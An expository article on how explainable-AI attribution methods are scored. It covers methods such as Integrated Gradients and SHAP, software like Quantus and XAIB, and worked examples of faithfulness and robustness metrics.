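# Shared Evaluation Software for Explainable AI: What Common Metrics Can and Cannot Show

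## Explanation methods and the problem of scoring them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. It deals mostly with black-box models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, whose workings people cannot follow even when they can inspect every parameter. A bank, for example, can have full access to such a model and still not know why it turned down a particular applicant. An explanation method takes the trained model and one input and returns an account of why the model gave its output.

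Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six of them on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. To help people decide which explanation to believe, researchers have built metrics, which are functions that score an explanation, and collected them in shared software such as Quantus and OpenXAI.

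### Attributions

Most of this software evaluates attributions, which are explanations that give every input feature a number for its importance. A feature may be a table column, a word or a pixel. Colouring each pixel by its number produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature model that can stand in for a loan decision. Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ their repayment record, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the model's score be x₁ × x₂, so a high income adds nothing if the repayment record is 0. An applicant with 1 on both gets a score of 1, and the question is how much of that score comes from income.

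The plain gradient, which many papers call saliency, is the slope of the score with respect to one feature while the others stay fixed. For this applicant it is 1 for each feature. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which again gives 1 for each feature. These add up to 2, although the score is only 1. Slopes also understate the importance of features whose effect has levelled off. If a model's output is 1 − e^(−5x), raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant even though it produced the entire output.

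Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by moving in a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the real input and averaging each feature's slope along the way, usually over 20 to 300 steps. Multiplying each average by the change in that feature gives attributions that add up to the change in the model's output between the two inputs. The attributions depend on which baseline someone chooses. With a baseline of (0, 0), income and repayment record get ½ each. With a baseline of (1, 0), which represents an applicant with the same income but a bad record, income gets 0 and the record gets 1.

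SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in the model's output when it is added. For the loan applicant, the two features get ½ each if an absent feature counts as 0. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so the exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, and most SHAP software approximates it. LIME makes copies of the input with features switched on or off at random, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attribution.

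Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which are image models whose layers produce grids of activations. It takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM maps show soft blobs rather than the fine grain of gradient maps.

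The methods give different answers in the loan example because they measure slightly different things about the model, not because of an arithmetic mistake. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind.

### The missing labels

Scoring a classifier is simple in principle. People label photographs "cat" or "dog", and a program counts how many of the model's predictions match. Most explanations have no such labels. A person can outline the dog in a photograph, but the network may have relied on the lawn. Writing down the correct attribution would require knowing how the model reached its output, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) give this in *Quantus* as the reason researchers keep inventing their own tests, with their own settings and sometimes contrary results.

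Besides the shortage of data, people disagree on what the correct label for an explanation would be. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". A map that is a good answer to one may be a bad answer to the other. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular methods are presented as algorithms without a statement of the problem they solve. For instance, the paper that introduced LIME never defines which features LIME should highlight, so whatever the algorithm returns counts as importance.

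In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, so an attribution meant to show what enters the model's calculation would be wrong to leave age out. But age's score would mislead a doctor who read the attribution as a list of things associated with the disease. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to decide the purpose of an explanation first and derive a test of correctness from it. Sarpong and Commey would be satisfied if authors stated their assumptions. Neither proposal provides a single set of correct answers for every use.

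Most metrics are designed to measure the narrower property of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a strict definition for images, under which a faithful map marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

### Why judging by eye is unsafe

Without labels, viewers naturally judge a heatmap by whether it makes sense to them. They are judging its plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person would expect. A heatmap can be plausible but not faithful, or the reverse.

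Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. An explanation of what the network had learned should degrade as those weights are replaced. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost at once, but viewers don't notice this by eye. The team also ran an ordinary edge detector, which has no access to any model, and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did react to the randomisation, so the result does not discredit every method, but it shows that viewers can't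 rely on how the maps look to tell the methods apart.

The strongest evidence for heatmaps had seemed to be one that Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. It highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be a shortcut, a cue that happened to go with one class in the training pictures. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heatmap would highlight a watermark even if the network had not learned to use it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version did learn the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell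 from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative.

All five methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, gave pixels in a watermarked area about twice the importance of the average pixel, whichever images the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone also looks at the map from a network that never learned the shortcut.

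Grad-CAM was not among the five, and the evidence on it is mixed. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network to associate a white corner square with cars. On clean images, which had no square, the peak of the Grad-CAM map still fell on that corner 92% of the time, against 56% for saliency. Brightness cannot explain this, since nothing in the corner was bright. But in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, so anyone looking at the map would think the network had relied on the right part of the image and would not learn why it failed.

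Explanations can become more plausible with little improvement in the model's behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds, planted shortcuts, and trained networks with objectives that push attribution onto the garment. The share of attribution on the garment rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy once the shortcut stopped working rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background masked out raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the plausibility of the attribution maps less.

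Inspecting a heatmap, however carefully, also cannot separate the model's errors from the explanation method's. An odd heatmap may accurately reflect a bad model or misrepresent a sound one. A sensible heatmap may result from two errors, when the model relies on the background and the method highlights the object regardless. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) lays out the four combinations of working and failing model and method, and shows that a viewer who judges by plausibility reaches the right conclusion only when both work. The paper adds that developers who inspect their own method's maps are prone to confirmation bias, and that a few hand-picked examples give no basis for comparing methods.

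### Three levels of evaluation

Evaluation can still involve people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation that differ in who takes part and what they do, and most later work has kept this scheme.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation on the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter has doctors use it for diagnosis and checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation written by a person helps. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive.

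Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or work out how to change an input to get a different output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for explanation quality and involves no people. For example, a program can delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Such tests are quick and inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them on thousands of images. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of model, and perhaps also for immature methods or where experiments on people would be unethical.

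Shared evaluation software automates this last level. Sarpong and Commey observe that most evaluations of attributions stop there and that studies with experts on real tasks remain rare. A change in the proxy also does not always come with a change in what it stands for. In the forward-simulation experiment of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted the model's output less well with explanations that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, but they did no worse when correctness fell to 55%.

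### Toolkits, benchmarks and leaderboards

There are now so many computed proxies that they are hard to survey. In their 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. Shared software comes in three forms, which papers do not always distinguish.

A toolkit is a library that offers many metrics through one interface. The user supplies the model, the data and the explanations, chooses a metric and its settings, and gets a number. In December 2022, Le, Nauta and colleagues searched for such libraries for *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, counting any that contained more than the code for a single metric, and found 17. Twelve were only for evaluation, and the other five were collections of explanation methods that included some metrics.

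A benchmark removes most of those choices by fixing the data, models, metrics and settings, so that only the explanation method varies. XAI-Bench, one of the 17, could run six attribution methods on synthetic data from the command line. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks methods by their benchmark scores. At the time of the survey, two projects, OpenXAI for tabular data and ExPMRC for reading comprehension, had websites where developers could submit results to a leaderboard.

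A toolkit score depends on the settings its user picked, so two people who report the same metric from the same library may have run different tests. Benchmark scores are easier to compare, but they are measured on the benchmark's own models and data, so a bank with a different model has to argue that the result carries over. A leaderboard ranks methods by score, and the ranking can look firm even when the gaps between methods are tiny.

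Readers can ask three questions about an explanation method's score. The first is whether another group running the same test would get the same number. The second is whether scores from two methods or two papers come from tests similar enough to compare. The third, which most readers care about, is whether the score measures the quality of the explanation at all. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. For example, the edge detector in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment always returns the same map for a given photograph, so its score on a metric with no random steps is perfectly reproducible. With the same model, images and settings, that score is also comparable with Grad-CAM's. But the map contains no information about the network, and only a test of the metric itself can show whether it would rank the edge detector last.

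## How shared evaluation software is built and what it contains

Whether two groups get the same score for an explanation depends on how their software turns a heatmap into a number. Quantus, a free Python package that users call from their own code, is a good example of this process. Le and colleagues recommended it to most developers of explanation methods because it is mature and well documented and handles more kinds of explanation than any other toolkit they found.

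### One evaluation from start to finish

The tutorial on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, uses a small image network called LeNet and 24 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of practice images. The user supplies the trained model, the images with their correct labels, and an attribution for each image. The attributions can come from a file or from another library, such as Captum, which provides explanation methods for PyTorch models. Each attribution must match its image in size, with one number per pixel.

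Hedström and colleagues give an example in which the rest takes three commands. It uses pixel flipping, a metric that removes pixels from most to least important and records how the model's score for the class changes. The first command creates the metric, sets removed pixels to black, and specifies that the order ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative. The second passes the model, images, labels and attributions to the metric, and the third plots the scores.

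The software does most of its work when the user applies the metric. Since release 0.2.0, the metrics in Quantus have shared a four-stage template, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, a copy of the project's release notes. The first stage, general preparation, puts the attributions on a common scale and drops their signs if the user chooses. The second does any preparation that only this metric needs, the third runs the calculation for each input, and the fourth does the final processing. For pixel flipping, the calculation sorts the pixels, blackens the top one, runs the model on the altered digit, stores the score and moves to the next pixel. The user gets 24 curves, one per digit, or the area under each curve.

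Some metrics need more than a stored attribution. Max-Sensitivity, a robustness metric, adds slight noise to the image, computes a new explanation and measures how much it differs from the original. The user must therefore also supply the function that produces explanations. The tutorial uses ten noisy copies per image, which requires 240 new explanations for 24 digits. Other metrics alter the model instead of the image, including one that automates the weight-randomisation experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

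To compare several explanation methods, the user lists the methods and metrics, and Quantus runs every combination. Max-Sensitivity with ten noisy copies and Max-Sensitivity with twenty count as two metrics. In the tutorial, the command for this averages the scores over all inputs, leaving one number per method and metric. A method that does very well on some digits and badly on others can look the same as one that is mediocre on all of them, unless the user checks the individual scores.

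### The replaceable parts

Users can replace almost every part of this procedure with their own function. The perturbation function sets how the metric alters an input, for instance by overwriting chosen pixels, blurring them or adding noise. If it overwrites pixels, it also needs a replacement value. Black is an awkward choice for MNIST because most of each image is already black, and blackening a black pixel changes nothing. That part of the curve therefore stays flat whatever the attribution. Quantus warns users when a perturbation has not changed the input.

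The sign setting matters when attributions can be negative. Suppose three features get attributions of 4, 1 and −2, where the negative value means that the feature lowered the score for the class. Pixel flipping removes them in the order 4, 1, −2 if it uses signed attributions, and in the order 4, −2, 1 if it uses absolute values. Both orders are defensible, because "important" can mean either "supports this class" or "has a large effect in either direction".

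Normalisation puts attributions from different methods on the same scale, but it can also change how the features rank. Until release 0.3.0, Quantus scaled positive and negative values separately by default, which turns 4, 1 and −2 into 1, 0.25 and −1. The new default divides every value by the largest absolute value, which gives 1, 0.25 and −0.5. If the metric then drops the signs, the old default makes the first and third features tie, although the first attribution was originally twice the size of the third. According to Ecosyste.ms, the default was changed because it treated positive and negative values unequally. Users who kept the default setting could get a different score from the same code after upgrading.

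Quantus also puts a wrapper around the model to handle the differences between PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main frameworks for neural networks. They can store the same image differently, with the colour channels before or after the height and width. The metrics work with ordinary arrays of numbers, so the wrapper converts these for the framework and converts the model's output back. It also lets the user choose between the model's raw scores and probabilities. Release 0.6.0 extended the PyTorch wrapper to text classifiers from the company Hugging Face, which filled a gap that Le and colleagues had noticed in an older version.

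This flexibility brings risks. Before release 0.2.0, users passed all their settings in a single list, and the software could ignore a misspelt setting name without warning. It now stops with an error. The maintainers also warn on PyPI that the inventors of the metrics have not checked these implementations, which may differ from the originals. They add that a metric may not measure the quality its inventors claimed. Their example is entropy, which measures how evenly the attribution is spread but is used as a proxy for the complexity of an explanation.

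### Six categories of metric

Hedström and colleagues sort the metrics into six categories. They count 27 metrics in Quantus, two each in Captum and AIX360 (IBM's explanation toolkit), and one in TorchRay. The PyPI page for Quantus 0.6.0 gives the total as more than 35 and lists 37 by name.

| Category | What the metrics test | Better score | Metrics in the paper | Metrics in 0.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
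| Faithfulness | Whether features with high attributions affect the output more | Higher | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Lower | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Whether the attribution falls inside a marked region, such as the outline of an object | Higher | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | How many features the explanation uses | Lower | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation deteriorates when the model's weights or the labels become random | Higher | 2 | 4 |
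| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys a stated rule, such as adding up to the change in output | Higher | 3 | 3 |

The directions are only a rule of thumb. Infidelity, for example, is in the faithfulness category but measures an error, so lower is better. A user who averages a whole category without checking each metric's documentation may be combining scores where higher is better with scores where lower is better.

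The categories also differ in how much they use the model. Faithfulness metrics run the model on altered inputs. Localisation metrics compare the heatmap with a region that somebody has marked, and Le and colleagues class most of them as tests of whether an explanation agrees with human knowledge. If a network recognises dogs by the lawn, a faithful heatmap will score poorly on localisation. Complexity metrics need only the attribution, so a map with one random bright pixel can score very well.

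### Releases and maintenance

Hedström and colleagues released version 0.6.0 of Quantus on 21 July 2025, and it is still the newest version on PyPI. An index entry for the code, *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus*, updated in December 2025, dates the last change to the same day in July and lists 58 open issues. The maintainers' page still describes the library as under active development.

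The last release, 0.6.0, rewrote five metrics, including pixel flipping, to process a whole batch at once. According to PyPI, existing faithfulness metrics now run at up to 12 times their previous speed. The developers compared the old and new code over 30 random runs per sample. Metrics without random steps gave matching numbers. For metrics with random steps, statistical tests showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. This agreement does not guarantee that a rerun under 0.6.0 will exactly reproduce an older paper's score.

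Many people are not using version 0.6.0, which accounted for 59% of downloads over one recent quarter. At least 5% of downloads were of versions older than the change in the normalisation default. Automated testing systems produce some of these downloads, so the figures are a rough guide to actual use. A quiet period in development keeps the current defaults fixed, but repairs may be slow, especially since the project has depended heavily on Hedström, who had made about half of its 1,505 changes at one count.

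### Libraries, pipelines and servers

Quantus is a metric library, so the user supplies the data and the model. A bank can test explanations of its own credit model if it has everything the metric needs. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted their 41 groups of metrics by what each one requires. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the input, and another 13 also need the model's outputs or internal activations. Seven alter the input, six alter or retrain the model, and two work only with data or models that have a known correct explanation. One of those two compares explanations with the known correct ones in a dataset, and it is the most popular group in the review, with 119 publications. A library can run this comparison only if the user supplies suitable data.

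A pipeline supplies the data and models along with the metrics. *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2025), from researchers at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, presents XAIB, which includes six small tabular datasets, ready-made models and several explanation methods. Two of the methods are controls, one that returns random numbers and one that always returns the same explanation. Each metric stores its score, whether higher or lower is better, and the dataset and model that produced the score. Users can swap in their own parts. XAIB also covers explanations that consist of similar examples from the data, while the earlier benchmarks its developers reviewed handled only attributions.

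The XAIB experiments show why replaceable data and models are useful. For one type of classifier trained on breast-cancer records, SHAP scored better than LIME on almost every metric, but with another dataset and model, LIME scored better on most of them. A benchmark with a fixed dataset would have produced only one of these results.

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) is a pipeline with a fixed set of tests. It collects more than 22 tests from earlier papers and runs them on more than 16 explanation methods. Each test consists of a dataset, a model and a pattern that a correct explanation should show. In one test, a model uses cough and fever in the same way, so both should get the same importance. In another, a network has learned from MNIST images whose edge pixels are always black, so those pixels should get no importance. Because the tests require a pattern rather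 than exact numbers, they can be used on methods with different scales. Each result is a number from 0 to 1. Researchers can look at every result, practitioners at five category scores, and beginners at a single overall score.

Belaid and colleagues run each experiment once, with the method's default settings and no fixed random seed, to imitate data scientists who apply a tool without tuning it or repeating the run. This makes the scores more realistic for such users, but a method with random steps may score differently on a second run, and a single run doesn't show by how much.

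When evaluation software runs on a server, the organisers run the test instead of the developer. They usually publish training data but keep the test data secret. Developers submit a method in a prescribed format, and the organisers run it and place it on a leaderboard. EXACT, an online platform for explanation methods, runs submitted code in this way. Keeping the test data secret makes it harder to tune a method to the test, and every method runs under the same version of the software. However, developers cannot choose the data or the model.

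The XAIB developers consider secrecy unnecessary when there are many metrics and setups, because a method can hardly be tailored to all of them. That is plausible when every result is reported, but a method's developer could still run the whole set privately and publish only the favourable results.

Other packages mainly add convenience. BEExAI (2024) supports large comparisons of attribution methods on a selected set of metrics. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025), a package from the company Arya.ai, generates explanations for tables and images and scores them. It uses Quantus to compute its image metrics, so image scores from the two packages do not independently confirm each other.

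The xai_evals documentation also shows that metric names and formulas can mislead, so users of such a package have to read the code to know what it computed. In Quantus, MPRT stands for "model parameter randomisation test", the metric based on Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. Seth and colleagues expand it as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness" and give a formula for the average change in the model's output when single pixels change. That formula leaves out the attribution, so a program that followed it with the same pixel changes would give every explanation method the same score. Their formula for complexity is the share of features with a non-zero attribution, which cannot exceed 1, but their own example reports 4.0 for a dataset with four features. The program evidently counted the features without dividing by the total.

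### What the collections cover

Le and colleagues counted 86 different metrics in the 17 toolkits they examined. Of these, 52 work on heatmaps and 51 on other lists of feature importance, and many work on both. Only two apply to decision trees or rules, and two to prototypes, which explain a class by showing typical examples. Eleven toolkits support images and nine support tables, while graphs and time series have one toolkit each. The same metric can have different names in different toolkits, such as Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus and Sensitivity in Captum. Le and colleagues also ran one metric in several toolkits and got very different numbers.

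They used the Co-12 criteria to find out which qualities these metrics address. The criteria are twelve properties of a good explanation that Nauta and colleagues had drawn up from the literature. They concern an explanation's content, presentation and fit with the user.

| Criterion | What it concerns | Metrics in the 17 toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How truthfully the explanation reflects the model | Many |
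| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Few |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs or equivalent models give the same explanation | Few |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Many |
| Contrastivity | How well it separates this outcome from other possible ones | Few |
| Covariate complexity | How complicated the features in it and their interactions are | None |
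| Compactness | How short it is | Few |
| Composition | Its format and structure | None |
| Confidence | Whether it includes information about probability | None |
| Context | Whether it meets the user's needs | None |
| Coherence | Whether it agrees with what people know | Many |
| Controllability | How far the user can interact with it | None |

Five of the twelve criteria had no metric in any toolkit. Quantus covered the most criteria, with six, and eight toolkits covered just one, usually correctness. So a researcher who gets good results on every metric in a toolkit may still have tested only a small part of what people want from explanations.

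The review by Dembinsky and colleagues shows how much of this imbalance comes from the research literature. It covers metrics in papers, whether or not any toolkit includes them. The reviewers found more than 400, many of them minor variants, so they merged them into groups and classified the groups by seven criteria of their own. Eighteen groups directly address fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and 12 address plausibility. Consistency and coverage, which means having an explanation for every case, get two groups each, and efficiency gets one. Twenty-five groups apply to attributions, but the reviewers found only two that anyone had applied to explanations in ordinary language. They caution that a small number need not mean neglect, since some properties, such as computing time, need only one metric.

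Some of the missing criteria may not suit software. Le and colleagues thought that controllability, confidence and context might be better left to user studies. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded criteria from earlier lists that could not be computed. A program can count the features in an explanation of a refused loan, but researchers would have to ask applicants whether those were the features they needed to hear about.

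The inventory of toolkits dates from December 2022, while the review Dembinsky and colleagues published in January 2026 rests on a literature search from January 2025. Coverage has widened only a little in the later software described here. XAIB has a metric for covariate complexity, one of the five gaps, and also covers six criteria in total. Quantus has since gained three robustness metrics and two variants of the randomisation test, in categories it already covered. Composition, confidence, context and controllability remain uncovered. This count depends on how metrics are classified, because the XAIB developers class agreement with human annotations as context, whereas Le and colleagues count agreement with human knowledge as coherence.

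## What the metrics compute

Metrics in the same category can favour opposite explanations because their formulas differ. For example, the model f(x) = 3a + 2b + c gives an output of 6 for the input (1, 1, 1). Replacing a with 0 lowers the output by 3, replacing b lowers it by 2, and replacing c lowers it by 1. Attribution A, (6, 4, 2), ranks the features correctly but doubles every effect. Attribution B, (1, 2, 3), reverses the order, although its values add up to the output of 6.

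### Faithfulness

Pixel flipping removes the features from the highest attribution to the lowest. In A's order (a, b, c) the outputs are 6, 3, 1 and 0. In B's order (c, b, a) they are 6, 5, 3 and 0. The score is usually the area under this curve. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, average the outputs before and after each step, multiply by the width of the step and add up the results. With steps of width 1, this gives:

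area for A = (6 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 = 7

B's area is 11. A lower area is better, because the output should fall quickly when the important features are removed first. Some papers instead report the average drop from the original output, which is 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B. For this measure, higher is better.

In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko call this kind of test "deletion" and pair it with "insertion", which starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A larger area is better for insertion, since restoring the important pixels first should bring the output back early. With (0, 0, 0) as the starting point, the insertion area is 11 for A and 7 for B. The features in this model act independently, so each insertion curve is the matching deletion curve turned upside down, and the two tests must rank A and B the same way. If features interact, the rankings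 can differ.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the attributions. The attributions (6, 4, 2), (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) all have a deletion area of 7, although the last greatly exaggerates the importance of feature a.

The shape of a heatmap also affects both scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varies the grid on which one explanation method computes its maps, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Sharper maps got better deletion scores and more spread-out maps got better insertion scores, perhaps because a spread-out map restores more of the secondary evidence early. In the insertion results of *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), a random baseline beat gradient times input in three of four comparisons. We can't tell from the score whether gradient times input is that poor on those images or insertion is unsuited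 to its scattered maps.

Both papers favor deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one far from it. The first steps also strongly affect either score. This is a reasonable argument for deletion, but only for the early part of the curve, since deletion also ends at an artificial image.

Faithfulness correlation takes the sizes of the attributions into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, compare many subsets S with the same number of features. For each subset, they add up the attributions φᵢ and measure how far the output drops when those features take the replacement value. The score is the correlation between the two quantities:

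faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

The best score is 1. With subsets of two features, the drops are 5 for {a, b}, 4 for {a, c} and 3 for {b, c}. A's sums are 10, 8 and 6, so their correlation with the drops is 1. B's sums are 3, 4 and 5, so their correlation is −1. A gets the best score even though it doubles every effect, because correlation ignores scale.

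An image has too many subsets of pixels to try them all, so software picks some at random, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used 100 subsets of 224 pixels each in LATEC, their benchmark for images and 3D data. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and these subsets can cover at most 22,400 of them, so the attributions of more than half the pixels never enter the correlation.

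Infidelity also depends on the scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change. They subtract a perturbation I from the input, compare the predicted change with the real one, square the difference and average over many perturbations:

infidelity = average of ( sum of φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

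Lower infidelity is better. If each perturbation removes one feature, A's errors are 3, 2 and 1, and its infidelity is (9 + 4 + 1)/3 = 14/3. B's errors are −2, 0 and 2, and its infidelity is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3. B scores better, even though it ranks the features in reverse. A scores no better than the attribution (0, 0, 0), whose infidelity is also 14/3.

Rescaling the attributions first can change the outcome. Dividing each map by the square root of its average squared value, as Hedström and Bommer's team do, puts A ahead. So does dividing by the largest absolute value, the current default in Quantus.

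| Metric | Better score | A = (6, 4, 2) | B = (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Lower | 7 | 11 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 11 | 7 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 1 | −1 |
| Infidelity, one feature at a time | Lower | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| The same, after dividing by the largest value | Lower | 2.07 | 2.96 |
| The same, after dividing by the root of the average square | Lower | 1.35 | 2.58 |

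However, rescaling can hide errors in magnitude. If the explanation is supposed to tell a user how many points each feature added to a credit score, A is wrong by a factor of two.

Infidelity has a related problem with units. Suppose a model computes 3a and a is 2. The gradient is 3, and gradient times input is 6. Changing a to 0 is a perturbation of 2, and the formula multiplies this by the attribution to predict the drop in output. The gradient gives the correct drop of 6, while gradient times input gives 12. Yeh and colleagues therefore use a modified formula for attributions that already include the input, and recommend comparing the two kinds separately.

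The choice of perturbations can largely decide which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that very small changes to single features make the gradient the best explanation. Setting one feature at a time to zero favours occlusion, a method that removes each feature and records the drop in the model's output. The Shapley value is the best explanation under a particular weighting of feature subsets.

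In the loan model x₁ × x₂ from the first section, removing either feature lowers the score by 1 for the applicant with 1 on both. If the metric removes one feature at a time, infidelity is therefore 0 for the attribution (1, 1) and ¼ for (½, ½). If the metric only removes both features together, the score still drops by 1, so infidelity is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (½, ½). A method's having the lowest infidelity may therefore only show that the method and the metric measure the effect of the same perturbations.

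Removing one feature at a time can favour an explanation that gives every feature zero importance. Suppose a bank approves a loan if at least one of two guarantors is sound, and both are. Removing either guarantor does not change the decision, so the attribution (0, 0) has a perfect infidelity of 0, although the approval depends entirely on the guarantors. Yeh and colleagues see a similar problem in images, where the neighbours of a missing pixel still carry most of its information, so they remove whole squares instead.

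Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness metrics can disagree even when they use the same model, input and replacement value. Their model has four features and an output of 20. They compare three attributions using one-at-a-time infidelity and two simpler tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops when the two highest-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it drops when only those two are kept.

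| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 14 | 19 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 15 | **13** |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | **19** | 14 |

Each attribution scores better on one test. Removing the first feature alone lowers the output by 12 points, more than removing any other single feature. But if the model keeps only the first two features, its output is just 1, so the first feature is evidently useful mainly in combination with others.

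Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors. A list of important features can mean that the model depended on them, that they were enough to produce the output, or that each changed the output by a stated amount. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so evaluators should pick a metric that tests the claim that matters for the explanation's use.

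Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. These notices list the principal reasons but not how much each one contributed, so nobody can compute a notice's infidelity without adding information. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks possible notices exactly as one version of faithfulness correlation does, so an auditor who used that version to check the procedure would always find that it had picked the best notice.

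### Robustness

Robustness metrics compare the explanations of slightly different inputs. Write Φ(x) for the attribution the method returns for input x, and ‖·‖ for the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

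A lower max-sensitivity is better. For the model 3a + 2b + c, the gradient is (3, 2, 1) everywhere, so its max-sensitivity is 0. Gradient times input returns (3a, 2b, c). With r = 0.1, the worst case is a change of 0.1 in a, which changes the attribution by 0.3. Software usually searches for the worst case by trying random changes, so it can underestimate the maximum but never exceed it. The definition also varies between papers. Hedström, Bommer and their co-authors divide by the length of the input, which turns 0.3 into 0.17.

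The local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the attribution by the size of the change that caused it:

local Lipschitz estimate = maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over nearby y

Lower is again better, and gradient times input scores 3 in the example. This ratio can become extremely large when a network's slope jumps. If a model's output is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, the gradient is 1 just above zero and 0 just below it. Two inputs 0.002 apart on either side of zero give a ratio of 500, and closer pairs give higher ratios. The max-sensitivity around the same point is only 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for this reason.

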